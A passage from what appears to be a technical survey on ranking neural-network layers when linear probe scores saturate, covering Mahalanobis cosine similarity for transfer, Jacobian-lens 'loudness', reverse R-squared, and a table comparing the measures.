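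A network can have high compression without having learned about gender in training. RoBERTa with random weights had a compression of 5.61 on the biographies, higher than that of the model fine-tuned on the original data. Debiasing can also raise or lower compression. Mendelson and Belinkov found that debiasing made shortcuts easier to extract, while Orgad and colleagues found that some methods raised compression and others lowered it.

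### Predicting transfer to new data

A probe can have a high AUROC on the data it was trained for and fail on related data. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, predict this from the directions of two probes. If *w* is the direction of the original probe and *v* that of a probe trained on the new data, their similarity is

*wᵀΣv* / (√(*wᵀΣw*) √(*vᵀΣv*)),

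where Σ is the covariance of the activations on the new data. Ordinary cosine similarity omits Σ and so gives every direction equal weight. But two probes can differ greatly in directions where the activations hardly vary and still make the same predictions.

Ying and colleagues tested this on three language models with 24 datasets about truthfulness, gender and general language tasks. In every condition, a linear fit on the similarities explained at least 93% of the variance in AUROC on the new data. With ordinary cosine similarity, the fit explained between 6% and 72%.

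They also explain why the relationship is nearly straight. Let *s* be the distance between the new class means along *w*, in units of the spread within the classes. AUROC is then Φ(*s*/√2), as in the first section. If the best probe separates the new classes very well, the similarity is close to *s*/√(4 + *s*²). As *s* grows, both curves level off at similar rates until they are close to 1.

There, the similarity levels off more slowly than AUROC. When *s* rises from 6 to 8, the similarity rises from 0.949 to 0.970, while AUROC rises by about 0.00001. The measure can therefore distinguish two probes that both transfer almost perfectly. But it can't rank layers on the data their own probes were trained for, because every probe has a similarity of 1 with itself. It also requires labels for the new data, and a researcher who has those labels can measure AUROC directly.

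### Finding where to probe without training probes

Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, try to predict, without labels or a search over every layer, where a probe will succeed. They use the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that first estimates how a change in a layer's activations would affect the final layer. Their score, loudness, is the logarithm of the total probability that the lens gives to words related to the property being probed.

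They tested it on two language models that navigate grids, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, by training probes to predict each model's next move from its written reasoning. On Qwen, the loudest layer was also the best one to probe. On GPT-OSS, linear probes had a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the four moves) of 0.80 at the loudest layer and 0.82 at the best one. Accuracy on GPT-OSS barely changed between layers 11 and 20, so choosing the middle layer would have worked about as well.

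Loudness was more useful for choosing tokens. At every layer of GPT-OSS, probes were 12 to 16 percentage points more accurate on the loudest tokens than on random ones. The relationship remained after Dimofte and colleagues removed words for directions and the tokens next to them. Accuracy could serve as the check because none of these probes was near its ceiling. The experiment did not test whether differences in loudness between saturated layers mean anything.

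### Equal probe scores on different geometries

Very different representations can all give a perfect probe score. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows this with simulated inputs, each generated from two hidden numbers whose true values are known. A linear probe predicts these numbers from a network's 1,024 features. Its *R*² was close to 1 both for networks trained to make the numbers linearly readable and for a network with random weights.

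Kutluozen and colleagues then fitted a linear map in the reverse direction, from the two numbers to the features. The reverse *R*², the share of the features' variance that the numbers explain, was 0.99 for a network trained with weight decay, 0.78 for one trained without it, and about 0.2 for the random network. In the network trained with weight decay, the features lay almost on a plane indexed by the two numbers. In the random network, they lay on a curved surface, and the probe used only the directions in which the numbers could be read linearly.

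Reverse *R*² can therefore differ between layers when the ordinary score is saturated, but it measures how much of the representation's variance a property explains. A layer that encodes many properties will score low on each. If layers A and B from the first section have 4,096 dimensions with the same amount of noise in every dimension, the class label explains 0.2% of the variance in A and 0.4% in B. Adding unrelated information to a layer lowers its score further, even if a probe can ignore that information.

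To make scores more comparable, Kutluozen and colleagues divide reverse *R*² by the largest value that the same number of factors could achieve, given how the variance is spread over directions. They also test whether a probe trained on one visual style works on another. By their measures, six pretrained image networks had more structure than a random network would have, but much less than the flat plane in the simulation. A low score can also come from a network that encodes a factor faithfully, but along a curve.

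### Comparing the measures on saturated language-model probes

Many of the studies of saturated language-model probes in earlier sections report one new measure alongside accuracy. Wilam measured margins, Reblitz-Richardson measured critical noise, and Pagani and colleagues measured codelength. These studies used different networks, properties and datasets, so their results do not show which measure is best.

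A researcher could compare the measures directly with a test based on Hai and Li's check on class separation. The researcher would compute selectivity, codelength, log-loss, margins and calibration for the same saturated layers of one model, then test which measure's ranking of the layers best predicts probe accuracy on a harder task with new sentences. This would test only how well the measures predict probe performance.

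### Information that a model does not use

None of these measures shows that a network uses the information a probe extracts. In one experiment, Orgad and colleagues left RoBERTa's weights unchanged and trained only the final classifier on gender-balanced data. Biased behaviour fell, although the representation, and therefore every probe score on it, stayed the same. Codelength can indicate which features a model is likely to adopt in later training, but this isn't evidence of what the model already does.

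To test whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information inside the network and observe the output, as Pagani and colleagues did when they erased frequency from a forecasting model. Such interventions can also disturb other information, so they need their own controls.

The table summarises the measures as ways to rank layers, with the strongest evidence for each.

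| Measure | Does it change at the ceiling? | Main confound | Cost | Best evidence of validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and AUROC | Hardly | Too few errors, wrong labels | One probe | Accuracy below the ceiling helps to predict fine-tuned performance |
| Selectivity | Yes, but only through the control task | How easily a probe can identify words | One extra probe | Distinguishes probes that memorise from probes that do not; little support for ranking layers |
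| Codelength | Yes, if one layer needs more examples | Amount of data, training procedure | About ten probes, with the computation of roughly one full probe | Predicts which features models adopt in fine-tuning, though with unfrozen networks |
| Surplus description length | Yes, if the loss reaches the tolerance | Choice of tolerance | Many probes and enough labels to reach the tolerance | Does not change as more labels arrive once the loss stays below the tolerance; few outside tests |
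| Usable information | Slightly; more with a restricted family | Choice of family, confident mistakes | Little extra training, but a large test set | Low values for single examples help to find wrong labels |
| Score normalised by headroom | No more than accuracy | Errors in the floor and upper reference point | Baselines and an estimate of the best possible score | Garg's simulations with exact reference points |
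| Margin or class separation, scaled by spread | Yes | Narrow datasets, few examples in many dimensions | No extra probe, but held-out data and an estimate of the spread | Hai and Li's ranking predicts AUROC on a harder task |
| Critical noise | Yes, if calculated from exact margins | Scale of the activations, coarse noise levels | No extra probe | Follows from the margins; little experimental support after rescaling |
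| Calibration error | Yes, but mainly through the fit of the probe | Regularisation, too few errors | No extra probe, but a large test set | Useful for judging a probe's probabilities; little support for ranking layers |
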